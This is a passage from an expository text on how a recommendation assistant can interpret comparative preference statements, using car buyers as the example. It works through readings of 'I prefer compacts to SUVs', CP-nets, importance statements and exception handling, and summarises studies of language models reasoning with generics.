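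Van Benthem also gave a version based on "bad", in which x ≻ y if y is bad among the two and x is not. The two versions can give different results. Suppose User One compares her two new compacts and calls the automatic good and the manual neither good nor bad. Only the good-based version yields a preference. If she compares her two used SUVs and calls the manual bad and the automatic neither, only the bad-based version yields a preference. In 2014 Hansson and Fenrong Liu combined the two versions, so that x ≻ y if either condition holds.

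The joint definition handles both pairs, but it can give contradictory results when a user has mixed feelings. If a buyer finds one car both good and bad (lovely to drive but very expensive to run) and the other neither, the definition implies that the first car is both better and worse than the second. A system that used the definition would have to make her choose either "good" or "bad" for the first car.

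The construction can't be reversed to derive "good" from "better", either. If the assistant knows only that x ≻ y, it can't tell whether x was good and y was middling, or x was middling and y was bad.

Gustafsson (2014) objects to this direction as well, partly on the ground that intrinsic goodness should be incorruptible, meaning that what is good in itself should stay good whatever is beside it. The new manual compact fails this test, since it is good beside an SUV but not beside its automatic twin. The objection is serious if van Benthem's "good" is meant to be the "good" of moral philosophy, but it matters much less for a shopper's remarks, which do vary with what she has just seen. Brogan could add that asking which of two cars is good amounts to asking which is better. That seems fair for pairs, but less so for the first rounds of the splitting method, where the shopper judges each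 car against a whole group.

### Preference as a difference in favouring

Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations*, starts from attitudes instead of words. Philosophers often treat a preference as a single attitude towards two things, such as a disposition to choose one over the other. Rabinowicz suggests that a person favours each thing separately, to some degree, and that preferring x to y consists in favouring x more. If f(x) is the degree to which she favours x, then

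x is preferred to y if and only if f(x) is greater than f(y).

The degrees need not be numbers, and some may be impossible to compare. Rabinowicz gives the example of admiring Mother Teresa and admiring Isaac Newton, two attitudes so different that they need not be equal, and neither need be greater than the other. The account also covers preferences that have little to do with choosing. We can prefer Mozart to Haydn, although we can't literally choose a composer, only which music to play.

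On Rabinowicz's account, preferences can't go in a circle, because to prefer one thing to another is to favour it more, and "more than" can't go in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She picks the first box over the second for its red ball, the second over the third for its green one, and the third over the first for its blue one. She can't favour each box more than the next all the way round, so her picks must reflect something besides how much she favours each box, perhaps whichever colour differs in the pair before her. An assistant that accepts this account would treat the cycle as a fault in her answers, and might ask her about the boxes one at a time.

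This partly answers Brogan, who said that degrees of goodness are really just betterness. Rabinowicz grants that we may have to compare attitudes with each other to measure their strength, but holds that each attitude is still about one thing. As with utilities, many different assignments of degrees also produce the same ranking. The account still leaves a listener with a practical problem, because a speaker who only calls something "good" conveys that its degree of goodness is high enough, but not what that degree is.

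### Better without being good

*Detaching Betterness From Value* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 2023) asks whether A can be better than B when neither has any value, good or bad. For example, someone may think a yellow spot would make an empty canvas better without thinking that the spotted canvas would be a good painting or that the empty one is bad. Similarly, a man may have no opinion about where an armchair stands until his partner moves it, and then say "This is better" because he can now reach the lamp without getting up.

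One reply is that reaching the lamp is useful, so the new position has value as a means. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that "instrumental value" has two senses. It can mean that the position is itself valuable, or merely that it leads to something, which is a fact, not an evaluation. Rabinowicz raised a different doubt in conversation with him. If "better" means "more valuable", then since robbing someone is better than killing him, robbing must be more valuable than killing, which sounds odd. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this less odd than Rabinowicz does, and does not claim that the examples settle the matter.

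The armchair example is weaker, since most people would say that the man likes being able to reach the lamp. The canvas example is more persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with Rabinowicz's account, which treats a preference as a difference in how much someone favours two things. If she does not favour either canvas to any degree, there is no such difference. Either she favours the yellow spot slightly, in which case she presumably sees some value in it, or preference is sometimes more than a difference between two separate attitudes.

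### Hearing only one kind of statement

A listener who hears only comparisons can recover "good" in Brogan's sense if one of the options is to go without. The assistant could ask User One whether she would rather have a certain car or nothing, starting near the middle of her ranking. At most four such questions would show which of the nine possible places holds the line between the cars she would take and those she would refuse. But she may not use "good" that way. Two monadic remarks could locate her own line between good and not good. If she says, with all eight cars in mind, that the used automatic compact is good and the new manual SUV is not, the line must fall between them, because they are neighbours in her ranking.

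A listener who hears only "good" and "not good" can learn more about User One's preferences when the comparison class changes. As long as she judges every car against the same eight, repeating her judgments leaves the same pairs unranked. When she judges cars within smaller groups, her standard shifts, and the listener can learn from those shifts, provided he or she knows which group User One has in mind each time.

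The yellow spot is also a reason for some caution in inferring from a user's comparisons how strongly she feels. She may answer a hundred questions of the form "which of these two is better?" without caring about any of the options, and her answers will look the same as those of someone who cares a great deal.

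## What "I prefer compact cars to SUVs" can mean

When a user says "I prefer compact cars to SUVs", the assistant has to work out which of the 16 pairs of one compact and one SUV she means. Logicians call the step from ranking single items to ranking kinds "lifting", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to do it.

### Eight readings and two users

*A Postulate-Based Analysis of Comparative Preference Statements* (Kaci, 2012) defines five readings. The strong reading requires every compact to be better than every SUV. The ceteris paribus reading requires this only of cars that are alike in every other respect. The optimistic reading requires at least one compact to be better than every SUV, so only the best car of each kind matters. The pessimistic reading requires at least one SUV to be worse than every compact, so only the worst car of each kind matters. The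 opportunistic reading requires only that some compact be better than some SUV.

Bienvenu and colleagues note that some logics replace "all other things being equal" with "all other things being normal", which suggests comparing a typical compact with a typical SUV. The statement could also mean that compacts are better than SUVs on average, or that for every SUV there is some better compact.

| Reading | The statement is true if | User One | User Two |
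|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | u(c) > u(s) for every compact c and every SUV s | fails (3 < 6) | fails (0 < 6) |
| Ceteris paribus | u(c) > u(s) whenever c and s have the same age and gearbox | holds (9 > 6, 7 > 4, 5 > 2, 3 > 0) | fails (1 < 3, 0 < 2) |
| Optimistic | the best compact beats the best SUV | holds (9 > 6) | holds (9 > 6) |
| Pessimistic | the worst compact beats the worst SUV | holds (3 > 0) | fails (0 < 2) |
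| Opportunistic | the best compact beats the worst SUV | holds (9 > 0) | holds (9 > 2) |
| Typical case | the typical compact beats the typical SUV (here, both new automatics) | holds (9 > 6) | holds (9 > 6) |
| Average | the mean utility of compacts is higher | holds (6 > 3) | holds (4.25 > 4) |
| Some better compact | each SUV loses to at least one compact | holds | holds |

User One prefers the compact in 13 of the 16 pairs. The strong reading is still false for her, because she prefers the new automatic SUV to the used automatic compact and both new SUVs to the used manual compact. User Two prefers the compact in only half the pairs, yet five of the eight readings make the sentence true for him.

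Two of those five verdicts depend on which cars are assumed to be typical. If the typical car is a used automatic, User Two prefers the typical SUV (3 to 1). The typical compact and the typical SUV may also differ in more than size. If most compacts are used automatics and most SUVs are new automatics, the statement is false even for User One (5 to 6).

The average depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If we take the square roots of User Two's utilities, the SUVs have the higher average, 1.96 to 1.66. With the original utilities, the SUVs also have the higher average if three quarters of the cars of each kind are used, 3.25 to 2.38.

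The last reading in the table is equivalent to the optimistic one when the buyer has a complete ranking of finitely many cars, because the best compact beats anything that any compact beats. When the ranking has gaps, the last reading is weaker, because a different compact could beat each SUV. Suppose a buyer prefers each compact to the SUV of the same age and gearbox but can't compare cars that differ in more than one way. Each SUV then loses to some compact, but no compact beats all the SUVs.

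Kaci points out that the strong reading implies the other four that she defines. If every car has a twin of the other kind, the ceteris paribus reading also implies the optimistic and pessimistic ones. The best SUV's compact twin is preferred to it, so the best compact must be too, which gives the optimistic reading. The worst compact is preferred to its SUV twin, and therefore to the worst SUV, which gives the pessimistic reading. Each compact has a higher utility than its SUV twin, so adding up the four pairs shows that the compacts also have the higher average, however we rescale the utilities.

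### How much each reading risks

An assistant that adopts a reading accepts the rankings that follow from it, any of which might be wrong. The sentence alone orders 16 pairs on the strong reading, four on the ceteris paribus reading, and none on the optimistic reading, because there the assistant learns that some compact beats every SUV but not which compact.

The assistant can infer more if it already knows that the user prefers new to used and automatic to manual, other things being equal, as both of our users do. The new automatic must then be the best car of each kind, and the used manual the worst. For each reading, we can count the pairs of one compact and one SUV that the assistant can now rank, and how many of them it ranks wrongly.

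| Reading | Pairs settled by the sentence alone | Pairs settled with the background knowledge | Wrong for User One | Wrong for User Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 16 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Ceteris paribus | 4 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Opportunistic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical case (new automatics) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

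Under the ceteris paribus reading, transitivity extends the four pairs to nine. If the user prefers the new automatic compact to the new automatic SUV, and prefers that SUV to the other three, then the user prefers the compact to all four SUVs.

No reading is best for every purpose. The opportunistic reading makes no mistakes here, but it would hardly ever help the assistant choose. The strong reading always gives an answer, but for User Two it does no better than chance. The ceteris paribus reading is clearly the best choice for User One because it settles nine pairs without error. Its three errors for User Two all involve used compacts, so it would also work well for him if he considered only new cars.

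### What has to be equal

"All else being equal" does not specify what "else" covers. Bienvenu and colleagues explain that von Wright held constant every variable the statement does not mention. This makes the meaning depend on the wording. Suppose User One says, "I prefer compacts, new or used, to SUVs." The added words give no new information, since every car is new or used. But they mention age, so an assistant that follows von Wright strictly no longer holds age constant. It then compares her used automatic compact (5) with the new automatic SUV (6), which makes the statement false. Kaci lists this dependence on wording as a defect that none of the other four readings shares.

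Doyle and Wellman, with Yoav Shoham, corrected the definition in 1991 by holding constant whatever is irrelevant to the two things compared, whether or not the speaker mentions it. Whether a car is "compact, new or used" does not depend on its age, so they hold age constant.

Neither version helps if no compact is like any SUV in all other respects. Suppose the assistant also records boot space, and every SUV has a bigger boot than every compact. There are then no pairs to compare, so "I prefer compacts to SUVs" comes out true whatever the user wants. Hansson's version avoids this by comparing the pairs that are as similar as possible, but the designer then has to say which differences matter most for similarity. A simpler solution may be to treat a big boot as part of what makes a car an SUV, as the user probably does.

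### When an option can be both

No car is both a compact and an SUV, but many preference statements compare things that can go together. A woman might say "I prefer a dog to a cat", for example, but some households have both. An assistant that compared every household with a dog to every household with a cat would sometimes compare a household with itself.

Halldén and von Wright solved this by comparing p-without-q with q-without-p:

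p is preferred to q if and only if (p and not q) is preferred to (q and not p)

So the statement is about having only a dog and having only a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives von Wright's way of explaining the rule, which considers what the speaker would want to change in each of the four situations she could be in:

| What she has now | What her preference comes to |
|---|---|
| A dog and a cat | If she had to lose one, she would rather lose the cat. |
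| Only a dog | She would rather stay as she is than swap the dog for a cat. |
| Only a cat | She would rather swap the cat for a dog than stay as she is. |
| Neither | She would rather get a dog without a cat than a cat without a dog. |

The rule tells the assistant nothing about whether she would like to have both, or whether she would rather have no pets at all.

The rule also covers statements about two different attributes. "I prefer compacts to automatics" sounds odd, but under the rule it compares manual compacts with automatic SUVs. With age held constant, it is true of User One (7 > 6 and 3 > 2), who gains 3 points from a compact and only 2 from an automatic. Kaci calls such a sentence a statement of importance because it shows which attribute the speaker would give up if she could not have both.

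The rule fails when one thing is a special case of the other. Hansson's example is preferring "I work hard and earn a lot of money" to "I work hard". Nobody can work hard and earn a lot without working hard, so p-without-q is impossible. Hansson therefore drops the "without" clause wherever it would produce a contradiction. The sentence then compares working hard for a lot of money with working hard for less, which is surely what the speaker meant. Similarly, "I prefer new compacts to compacts" compares new compacts with used ones.

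### Why general comparisons tolerate exceptions

Kaci considers the strong and ceteris paribus readings the most natural of the five, but neither leaves room for exceptions. General statements in everyday language usually do. Linguists call sentences such as "Birds fly" generics. The standard analysis, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, summarise, puts a silent operator in the sentence, so that "A lion has a tail" means roughly

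if x is a lion, then typically x has a tail.

"Typically" does not simply mean "in most cases". People reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are, and accept "Ducks lay eggs", although only female ducks do.

Comparisons of kinds are harder to fit into this analysis. Nickel (2010) argues in *Generic Comparisons* that sentences such as "girls do better than boys in grade school" cause severe problems for existing accounts. If we apply the analysis to pairs, the sentence would mean that typically, if x is a girl and y is a boy, x does better than y. That seems too strong, because people accept the sentence while knowing that a great many boys do better than a great many girls.

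Nickel proposes that generic sentences have a logical form closer to that of sentences with ordinary plurals, especially definite ones like "the girls". A teacher can say that the girls in her class did better than the boys this year without implying anything about each pair of pupils. She is comparing two groups, so she would not be wrong just because a few boys were at the top of the class. Nickel argues that treating generics this way explains why so little is required for sentences like the one about grade school to be true.

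This fits the way User Two might talk. If he says he prefers compacts to SUVs, "typically, a compact beats an SUV" is a poor account of what he means, since it is true of only half the pairs, but a comparison of the two groups could still favour compacts. The analogy with plurals does not show how to compare the groups, though. The teacher might have meant the average mark or the top few pupils, and User Two's sentence is ambiguous in the same way.

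Listeners may take such sentences to mean more than speakers intend. The linguist Mark Liberman, in *Generic comparisons* (Language Log, 2011), complains about reports of research that make claims like "men are happier than women". The research typically finds a difference between two distributions that may overlap a great deal, but Liberman thinks most of the public hear a general and essential property of the groups. He half-seriously proposed that scientists stop using such plurals to report statistical differences. User Two's averages for compacts and SUVs differ by only a quarter of a point. If that were his reason for saying he prefers compacts, an assistant that stopped showing him SUVs would make the mistake that worries Liberman.

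The order of the terms can also suggest something the sentence doesn't state. *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math* (Chestnut and Markman, 2018) argues that the sentence in its title can suggest that boys have more raw talent, even though it states that the two groups are equal. The group named second is the reference point, so it seems more typical. Similarly, a buyer who says "I like compacts as much as SUVs" may be treating the SUV as the usual choice, but the assistant should still record a tie.

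### Choosing a reading by what follows from it

Kaci decides between readings by asking which inferences a designer wants to allow. Her paper lists nine principles and checks each reading against them. One is coherence, which requires that a user who prefers compacts to SUVs does not also prefer SUVs to compacts. The opportunistic reading violates it. User One's best compact beats her worst SUV (9 > 0) and her best SUV beats her worst compact (6 > 3), so both statements would be true of her.

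Other principles concern what the assistant can conclude when one of the two categories is narrowed. If User One prefers compacts to SUVs, the pessimistic reading lets the assistant conclude that she prefers used compacts to SUVs, because removing some compacts cannot make the worst remaining one any worse. The optimistic reading does not, because her best used compact (5) scores lower than her best SUV (6). Narrowing the SUVs instead reverses the results. The optimistic reading lets the assistant conclude that she prefers compacts to new SUVs, but the pessimistic reading does not, because her worst compact (3) scores lower than her worst new SUV (4).

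*Characterization of Positive and Negative Information in Comparative Preference Representation*, a second paper by Kaci from the same year, looks more closely at the optimistic and pessimistic readings. Many rankings can satisfy a statement on either reading, so a system needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule is to rank every outcome as high as the statements allow on the optimistic reading, and as low as they allow on the pessimistic reading.

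The two readings differ in how they rank options the user did not mention. Suppose the dealer also sells estate cars. After "I prefer compacts to SUVs", the optimistic reading ranks estates level with compacts, and the pessimistic reading ranks them level with SUVs. Kaci explains that the optimistic reading treats the sentence as a rejection of SUVs, so anything else is acceptable, while the pessimistic reading treats it as a wish for a compact, so nothing else satisfies it. The paper identifies one set of principles that only the optimistic reading fully satisfies and a mirror-image set for the pessimistic reading, and leaves the choice to the designer.

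With these rules, the two weaker readings produce much the same rankings as the strong reading. If "I prefer compacts to SUVs" is the only statement the assistant has, both rules put all four compacts above all four SUVs. The optimistic reading required only one compact to beat every SUV, but the assistant has now ordered all 16 pairs and makes the same mistakes as on the strong reading, three for User One and eight for User Two. However, the assistant can give up some of these rankings when the user adds an exception, whereas on the strong reading the exception would contradict her earlier statement.

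### What people seem to mean

A designer who picks a reading for its logical properties may still pick one that users don't intend. Da Silva Neves and Kaci, in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics* (2009), tried to find out which reading best fits people's preferences. They asked 30 first-year psychology students in Toulouse to rank eight restaurant menus, each combining fish or meat, white or red wine, and cake or ice cream. The students also compared every pair of menus, as well as fish with meat, white wine with red, and cake with ice cream.

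The researchers extracted three to seven general statements, such as "meat over fish" or "with red wine, meat over fish", from each student's answers. For each reading, an algorithm ranked the menus using only those statements, and the researchers measured the distance between this ranking and the student's own. A smaller distance means a better fit.

| | Ceteris paribus | Strong | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
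|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students whose statements led to a contradiction | 36.6% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean distance for the favourite menu | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mean distance over the menus ranked (19 students) | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 |

Da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that the optimistic and pessimistic readings are psychologically more plausible than the other two, but the evidence for this is weak. The distances over all the menus slightly favour the ceteris paribus and strong readings, although the paper presents them as broadly confirming its conclusion. The distances for the favourite menu may partly reflect how coarse the rankings are. In the paper's worked example, the optimistic ranking has only three levels, so no menu can be far from the top, while the ceteris paribus ranking has five.

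The ceteris paribus reading also produced more than three times as many contradictions as the strong reading, which is puzzling. Any ranking that satisfies a statement on the strong reading satisfies it on the ceteris paribus reading too, so statements that are consistent on the strong reading must also be consistent on the ceteris paribus one. Something other than the definitions must be responsible, perhaps the way the researchers ran the algorithms. And the study tested how well each reading reconstructs a person's ranking, which is not quite the same as testing what she would mean by "I prefer meat to fish".

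Another approach is to look for clues in the speaker's wording. Patel's doctoral thesis, *Preference Handling in Decision-Making Problems* (2016), suggests phrases that could mark each reading when someone is choosing a university. "I definitely want to be in London" would suggest the strong reading, and "at equivalent rank, I prefer London universities" the ceteris paribus one. "I would go for a London university any day" might be optimistic, and "It will certainly not be a Paris university" pessimistic.

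Patel began with 71 written French dialogues in which people made enquiries of a yellow-pages service, marked 206 expressions of preference in them, and compiled a lexicon of 45 verbs and 29 other words. To test the method, Patel then had 56 people answer nine questions online about the laptop they would like to buy, and sorted their 535 expressions of preference by form:

| Form of the answer | Share | Readings that Patel associates with it |
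|---|---|---|
| A direct answer in words ("Not very") | 33.1% | strong or ceteris paribus |
| A number | 33.6% | any |
| A plain statement ("The laptop needs to have good speakers") | 18.1% | strong or ceteris paribus |
| A comparison ("I would prefer Windows 8 to MacOS") | 8.9% | optimistic or pessimistic |
| A condition ("It's not as important if I own an external hard drive") | 5.2% | optimistic or pessimistic |

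The most useful finding may be that fewer than one in ten expressions was an explicit comparison, though this is partly because many of the questions asked for a number or a yes-or-no answer.

The results do not show which reading anyone intended, because each form is compatible with at least two and Patel did not ask the follow-up questions that would have separated them. The link between wording and reading is also uncertain. The thesis treats a negation as a sign of the pessimistic reading in its example about Paris, but its table of cues lists negating words under the optimistic one. The table agrees better with Kaci's account, in which the optimistic reading expresses rejection.

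### How language models handle general statements

Many assistants now run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text. These models have no explicit rule for lifting, so how they read a general preference depends on what they have learned about such sentences. Recent studies have tested them on generics like "Birds fly" rather than on comparisons of kinds, so the studies give only indirect evidence.

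Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we can defeasibly infer that Tweety flies, meaning that we should withdraw the conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Several of the best models handled many patterns well, but most of the 28 either failed to distinguish defeasible inferences from strictly valid ones or treated the generics as universal statements. A model that treated "I prefer compacts to SUVs" as a universal statement would be using the strong reading. Step-by-step reasoning often made the models worse. Among those that had scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by about 11% on average. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

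Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked what makes a model accept a generic in the first place. They started from a formula that Ryu and colleagues had fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 to +3. P is how likely they think a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property indicates that kind rather than similar ones, from −3 to +3. When P is only 10, the formula gives −1.41 for a property that is not distinctive (C = 0) and 0.71 for one that is (C = 2), so people tend to accept the sentence in the second case. When P is 90, the same increase in C raises the rating only from 1.79 to 2.31. Distinctiveness therefore matters most when a property is rare, which helps explain why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria".

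Twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026, rated the same kinds of sentences. The two factors affected their ratings in the same direction as people's, though the interaction between the factors was less clear. Like people, the models favoured properties characteristic of a kind, but unlike people, they gave almost no extra weight to striking or dangerous properties. Their ratings depended most on whether they judged the statement to be factually true.

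That last result could be a problem for preference statements. A model can check "Ducks lay eggs" against its training text about ducks, but it has no such text for checking whether User One prefers compacts.

*Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) adds that a model's size can affect whether it distinguishes two kinds of generic statement. "Airplanes have wings" describes something that belongs to being an airplane, whereas "airplanes carry passengers" is merely true of most of them. All the models in the study were sensitive to how common a property is, but only the largest separated the two kinds once the researchers had controlled for how common and how distinctive the properties were. Similarly, one buyer may like compacts because they are small, while another may like them only because most of the ones she has driven were cheap to run, and would happily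 consider an SUV that was too.

### How a system can ask

Nobody has shown that people usually intend one reading, and a speaker may not have any reading in mind. Patel cites psychologists who hold that people construct their preferences while answering questions instead of recalling them. If so, asking a buyer whether she meant her remark "ceteris paribus" would be pointless even if she knew the term. Questions about particular cars are easier to answer, and the answers show which readings are true of her.

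If the assistant already knows that she prefers new to used and automatic to manual, five such questions are enough to test the four main readings. The question "Would you take a used manual compact over a new automatic SUV?" tests the strong reading. It compares the worst compact with the best SUV, so if she says yes, she prefers every compact to every SUV. Each of the other four questions compares a compact with its twin, the SUV in the same condition and with the same transmission. All four together test the ceteris paribus reading, the new automatics alone test the optimistic reading, and the used manuals alone test the pessimistic one.

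Both of our users would answer no to the question about the used manual compact and the new automatic SUV, which rules out the strong reading. We can then tell the users apart by their choice between the used manuals. User One picks the compact (3 to 0), and User Two picks the SUV (2 to 0).

These questions do not cover options the user left out, so Patel proposes asking about a third option. If a buyer says she prefers Windows to MacOS, but MacOS to Windows on a laptop with a small screen, the system can ask whether Chrome OS would also be acceptable. If it would, the system uses the optimistic reading, and otherwise the pessimistic one. The car buyer's assistant could likewise ask whether an estate would be acceptable.

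The assistant often doesn't need to ask anything. If the dealer has only a new automatic compact and a new automatic SUV, the strong, ceteris paribus and optimistic readings all favour the compact, and the pessimistic reading is consistent with that choice. The assistant needs to ask only when the readings conflict for the cars on offer, as they do for a used manual compact and a new automatic SUV.

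## Combining statements: conditions, exceptions, goals and dislikes

Buyers usually say more than one thing about the car they want, and statements that can each be satisfied alone can conflict when combined. Suppose User One says "I prefer compacts to SUVs" and then "I prefer new cars to used ones". On the strong reading, the first statement means that every compact must rank above every SUV, so the used automatic compact must rank above the new automatic SUV. The second statement requires the opposite order for the same two cars, so no ranking satisfies both statements.

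The strong reading is still too restrictive if "better" is softened to "at least as good". Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, prove that several such statements together allow only three grades. Items that meet every stated preference are at the top, items that meet none are at the bottom, and all the others are equally good and rank in between. If high pay beats low pay and short hours beat long ones, a well-paid job with long hours must be exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours, and the user cannot add later that pay matters more to her. If User One also says she prefers automatics to manuals, six of her eight cars tie, although their utilities run from 2 to 7.

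The ceteris paribus reading avoids the clash. Her remark about size applies only to cars of the same age and gearbox, and her remark about age applies only to cars of the same size and gearbox, so the two never apply to the same pair. However, we can't infer from either remark whether she prefers a used compact or a new SUV.

This reading also needs enough cars to compare. Suppose a dealer has only a new automatic compact and a used manual SUV. The compact is better on all three attributes, but no single statement compares cars that differ in all three. The assistant has to link them by transitivity through cars the dealer doesn't have, such as a new automatic SUV and a used automatic SUV. Doyle and Wellman warn that if the assistant leaves out these intermediate cars, it can't conclude that the compact is better.

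### How a CP-net works

A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a graph that stores ceteris paribus statements, each about one attribute. Every attribute has a node. If a buyer's preference about size depends on the car's age, an arrow runs from age to size, and age is called a "parent" of size. Each node has a table that gives the buyer's preference about that attribute for every combination of its parents' values.

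User One's three statements (compact over SUV, new over used, automatic over manual) have no conditions, so her graph has three nodes and no arrows. The system compares two cars by changing one attribute at a time. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, call such a change an "improving flip" if the user prefers the new value. One car beats another if a series of improving flips leads from the second car to the first.

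For User One, a car beats another exactly when it has every preferred feature that the other has and at least one more. This rule ranks 19 of the 28 pairs. In each of the other nine pairs, such as the new manual compact (7) and the new automatic SUV (6), each car has a preferred feature that the other lacks. Her statements are consistent with 48 of the 40,320 possible complete rankings of the eight cars.

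User Two's preference about size depends on age:

| Attribute | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Age | none | new over used |
| Gearbox | none | automatic over manual |
| Size | age | if new, compact over SUV; if used, SUV over compact |

Suppose the assistant has to determine whether the user prefers a new automatic SUV (utility 6) to a used manual compact (utility 0). It can change the compact to an SUV, since he prefers SUVs among used cars, then change used to new, and then manual to automatic. His utility rises from 0 to 2, 5 and 6. The order of the flips matters, because changing used to new first leads to the new manual compact (utility 7), and no improving flip leads from there to an SUV.

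User Two's statements settle 22 pairs, three more than User One's. Among cars with the same gearbox, they produce a complete ranking: new compact, new SUV, used SUV, used compact. The ceteris paribus reading implies that age matters more to him than size, though he never said so. He prefers a new SUV, which is the wrong size for its age, to a used SUV, which is the right size. According to *CP-nets*, violating a preference about any parent is worse than violating one about its child, although the statements may not settle whether it is worse than violating two or more preferences lower down.

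### What is easy and what is hard to compute

Finding the best car is easy if the graph has no cycles. The system starts with the attributes that have no parents, gives each its preferred value, and then follows the arrows to the remaining attributes. For User Two it picks new and automatic, and then compact because the car is new. If the dealer has only used cars, the system fixes the age at "used" and follows the same procedure to find his best used car, the automatic SUV (3). The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

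Comparing two given cars can be much harder, because the system may have to search for a series of flips. If the attributes are two-valued and the graph is a tree, the time grows with the square of the number of attributes. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, including those with cycles. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that problems this hard can take exponential time. The proof uses the fact that a flip, like an action in a plan, is possible only under certain conditions. Checking whether a set of statements is consistent is equally hard.

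An assistant that only has to show a list can simply avoid putting any car above one that is provably better. This is easier than proving that the upper car in each pair is better. Brafman and Domshlak note that a system can quickly sort a long list this way if the graph has no cycles. But User One might then see the new automatic SUV above the new manual compact, an order that is compatible with everything she said but contradicts her actual ranking.

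Another advantage of graphs without cycles is that their statements are always consistent. *CP-nets* describes natural examples with cycles as hard to think of, since a cycle implies that all the attributes in it are equally important. Goldsmith and colleagues give the example of a diner who wants meat with red wine and red wine with meat, but fish with white wine and white wine with fish. These statements are consistent, and no graph without a cycle can express them, but they don't settle which of the two matching dinners is better.

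Other cycles are contradictory. Suppose a buyer wants a compact if the car is new and an SUV if it is used, but also wants a used car if it is a compact and a new one if it is an SUV. Improving flips then lead from the new SUV to the new compact, the used compact, the used SUV and back to the new SUV.

Indifference can cause a contradiction even without a cycle in the graph. Suppose a buyer doesn't care whether a car is black or white but wants the seats to match. If we read her indifference ceteris paribus, a black car with black seats is as good as a white car with black seats, and a white car with white seats is as good as a black car with white seats. But she prefers each matching car to the mismatched car of the same colour, so the black car with black seats is better than itself. She probably meant only that she likes the two matching cars equally.

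### Which attribute matters more

The pairs that a CP-net leaves open matter when the best car is too expensive or out of stock. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, therefore add statements of importance. "Age matters more to me than size" means that an improvement in age is worth any loss in size if everything else stays the same. In symbols, if the user prefers x to x′ in the more important attribute, then

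(x, y, w) ≻ (x′, y′, w)

for all values y and y′ of the less important attribute and all values w of the rest.

If User One says that age matters more to her than size, and size more than gearbox, the assistant can settle eight of her nine open pairs. The remaining pair is the used automatic compact (5) and the new manual SUV (4). The SUV is better on age, but the compact is better on both size and gearbox, and no statement about two attributes covers that trade-off. Brafman and colleagues leave out statements that weigh three or more attributes because they doubt that people naturally make such statements and because handling them would slow the system down.

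For User Two, "size matters more to me than gearbox" settles five of his six open pairs, and "age matters more to me than gearbox" settles the last. Importance can also depend on circumstances. A traveller may care more about the length of a flight than about the airline if she has to give a talk the next day, but more about the airline otherwise.

*Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2012) describes a system in which users only state their preferences and priorities. The program arranges these into a graph, then compiles them into numbers.

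### Rules with exceptions

People often give a general rule and then an exception. User Two might say, "I prefer compacts to SUVs, but among used cars I prefer SUVs." Even on the ceteris paribus reading, the two statements contradict each other about used cars. A listener would assume the exception takes priority.

Ciaccia, Martinenghi and Torlone (2025), in *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains*, turn this assumption into a procedure for searching databases. Their example is a customer who prefers white wine to red but prefers Amarone, a red, to white. They treat one statement as more specific than another if the second reverses every pair the first orders and also orders other pairs. The system then removes the conflicting pairs from the more general statement, which becomes "white over any red except Amarone". In a list of six wines, removing the conflict reduced the number that could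 count as best from five to three.

For User Two, the general statement orders four pairs and the exception reverses two of them. As a result, he prefers compacts among new cars and SUVs among used ones, which is the conditional preference in his CP-net.

The procedure does not always work so neatly. Suppose the assistant uses the strong reading of "I prefer compacts to SUVs" and User Two also says he prefers new SUVs to used ones.

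1. His exception puts used SUVs above used compacts, so the assistant deletes the opposite preference.
2. The general statement still puts used compacts above new SUVs.
3. New SUVs are above used SUVs.
4. By transitivity, used compacts are above used SUVs, which is the preference the assistant has just deleted.

If the assistant deletes it again, the ranking is no longer transitive. Ciaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always remove every such conflict and keep the ranking transitive. They recommend keeping it transitive, since a cycle could leave a search with no best result. They also identify two orders of repair that minimize the remaining conflicts. In the worst case, the number of items that only one of the two orders recommends grows in proportion to the catalogue. The ceteris paribus reading avoids the problem in User Two's case because it never compares a used compact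 with a new SUV.

Exceptions can also come from unusual circumstances. *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) combines preference statements with statements about what is normal, so a system can derive a goal by default.

### Assuming that priorities decide

An assistant can infer more of a user's unstated preferences if it assumes something about how people choose. A lexicographic model ranks attributes by importance and compares two options on the most important attribute where they differ, just as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter where they differ. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, accept a conclusion if it holds in every lexicographic model that fits the user's statements.

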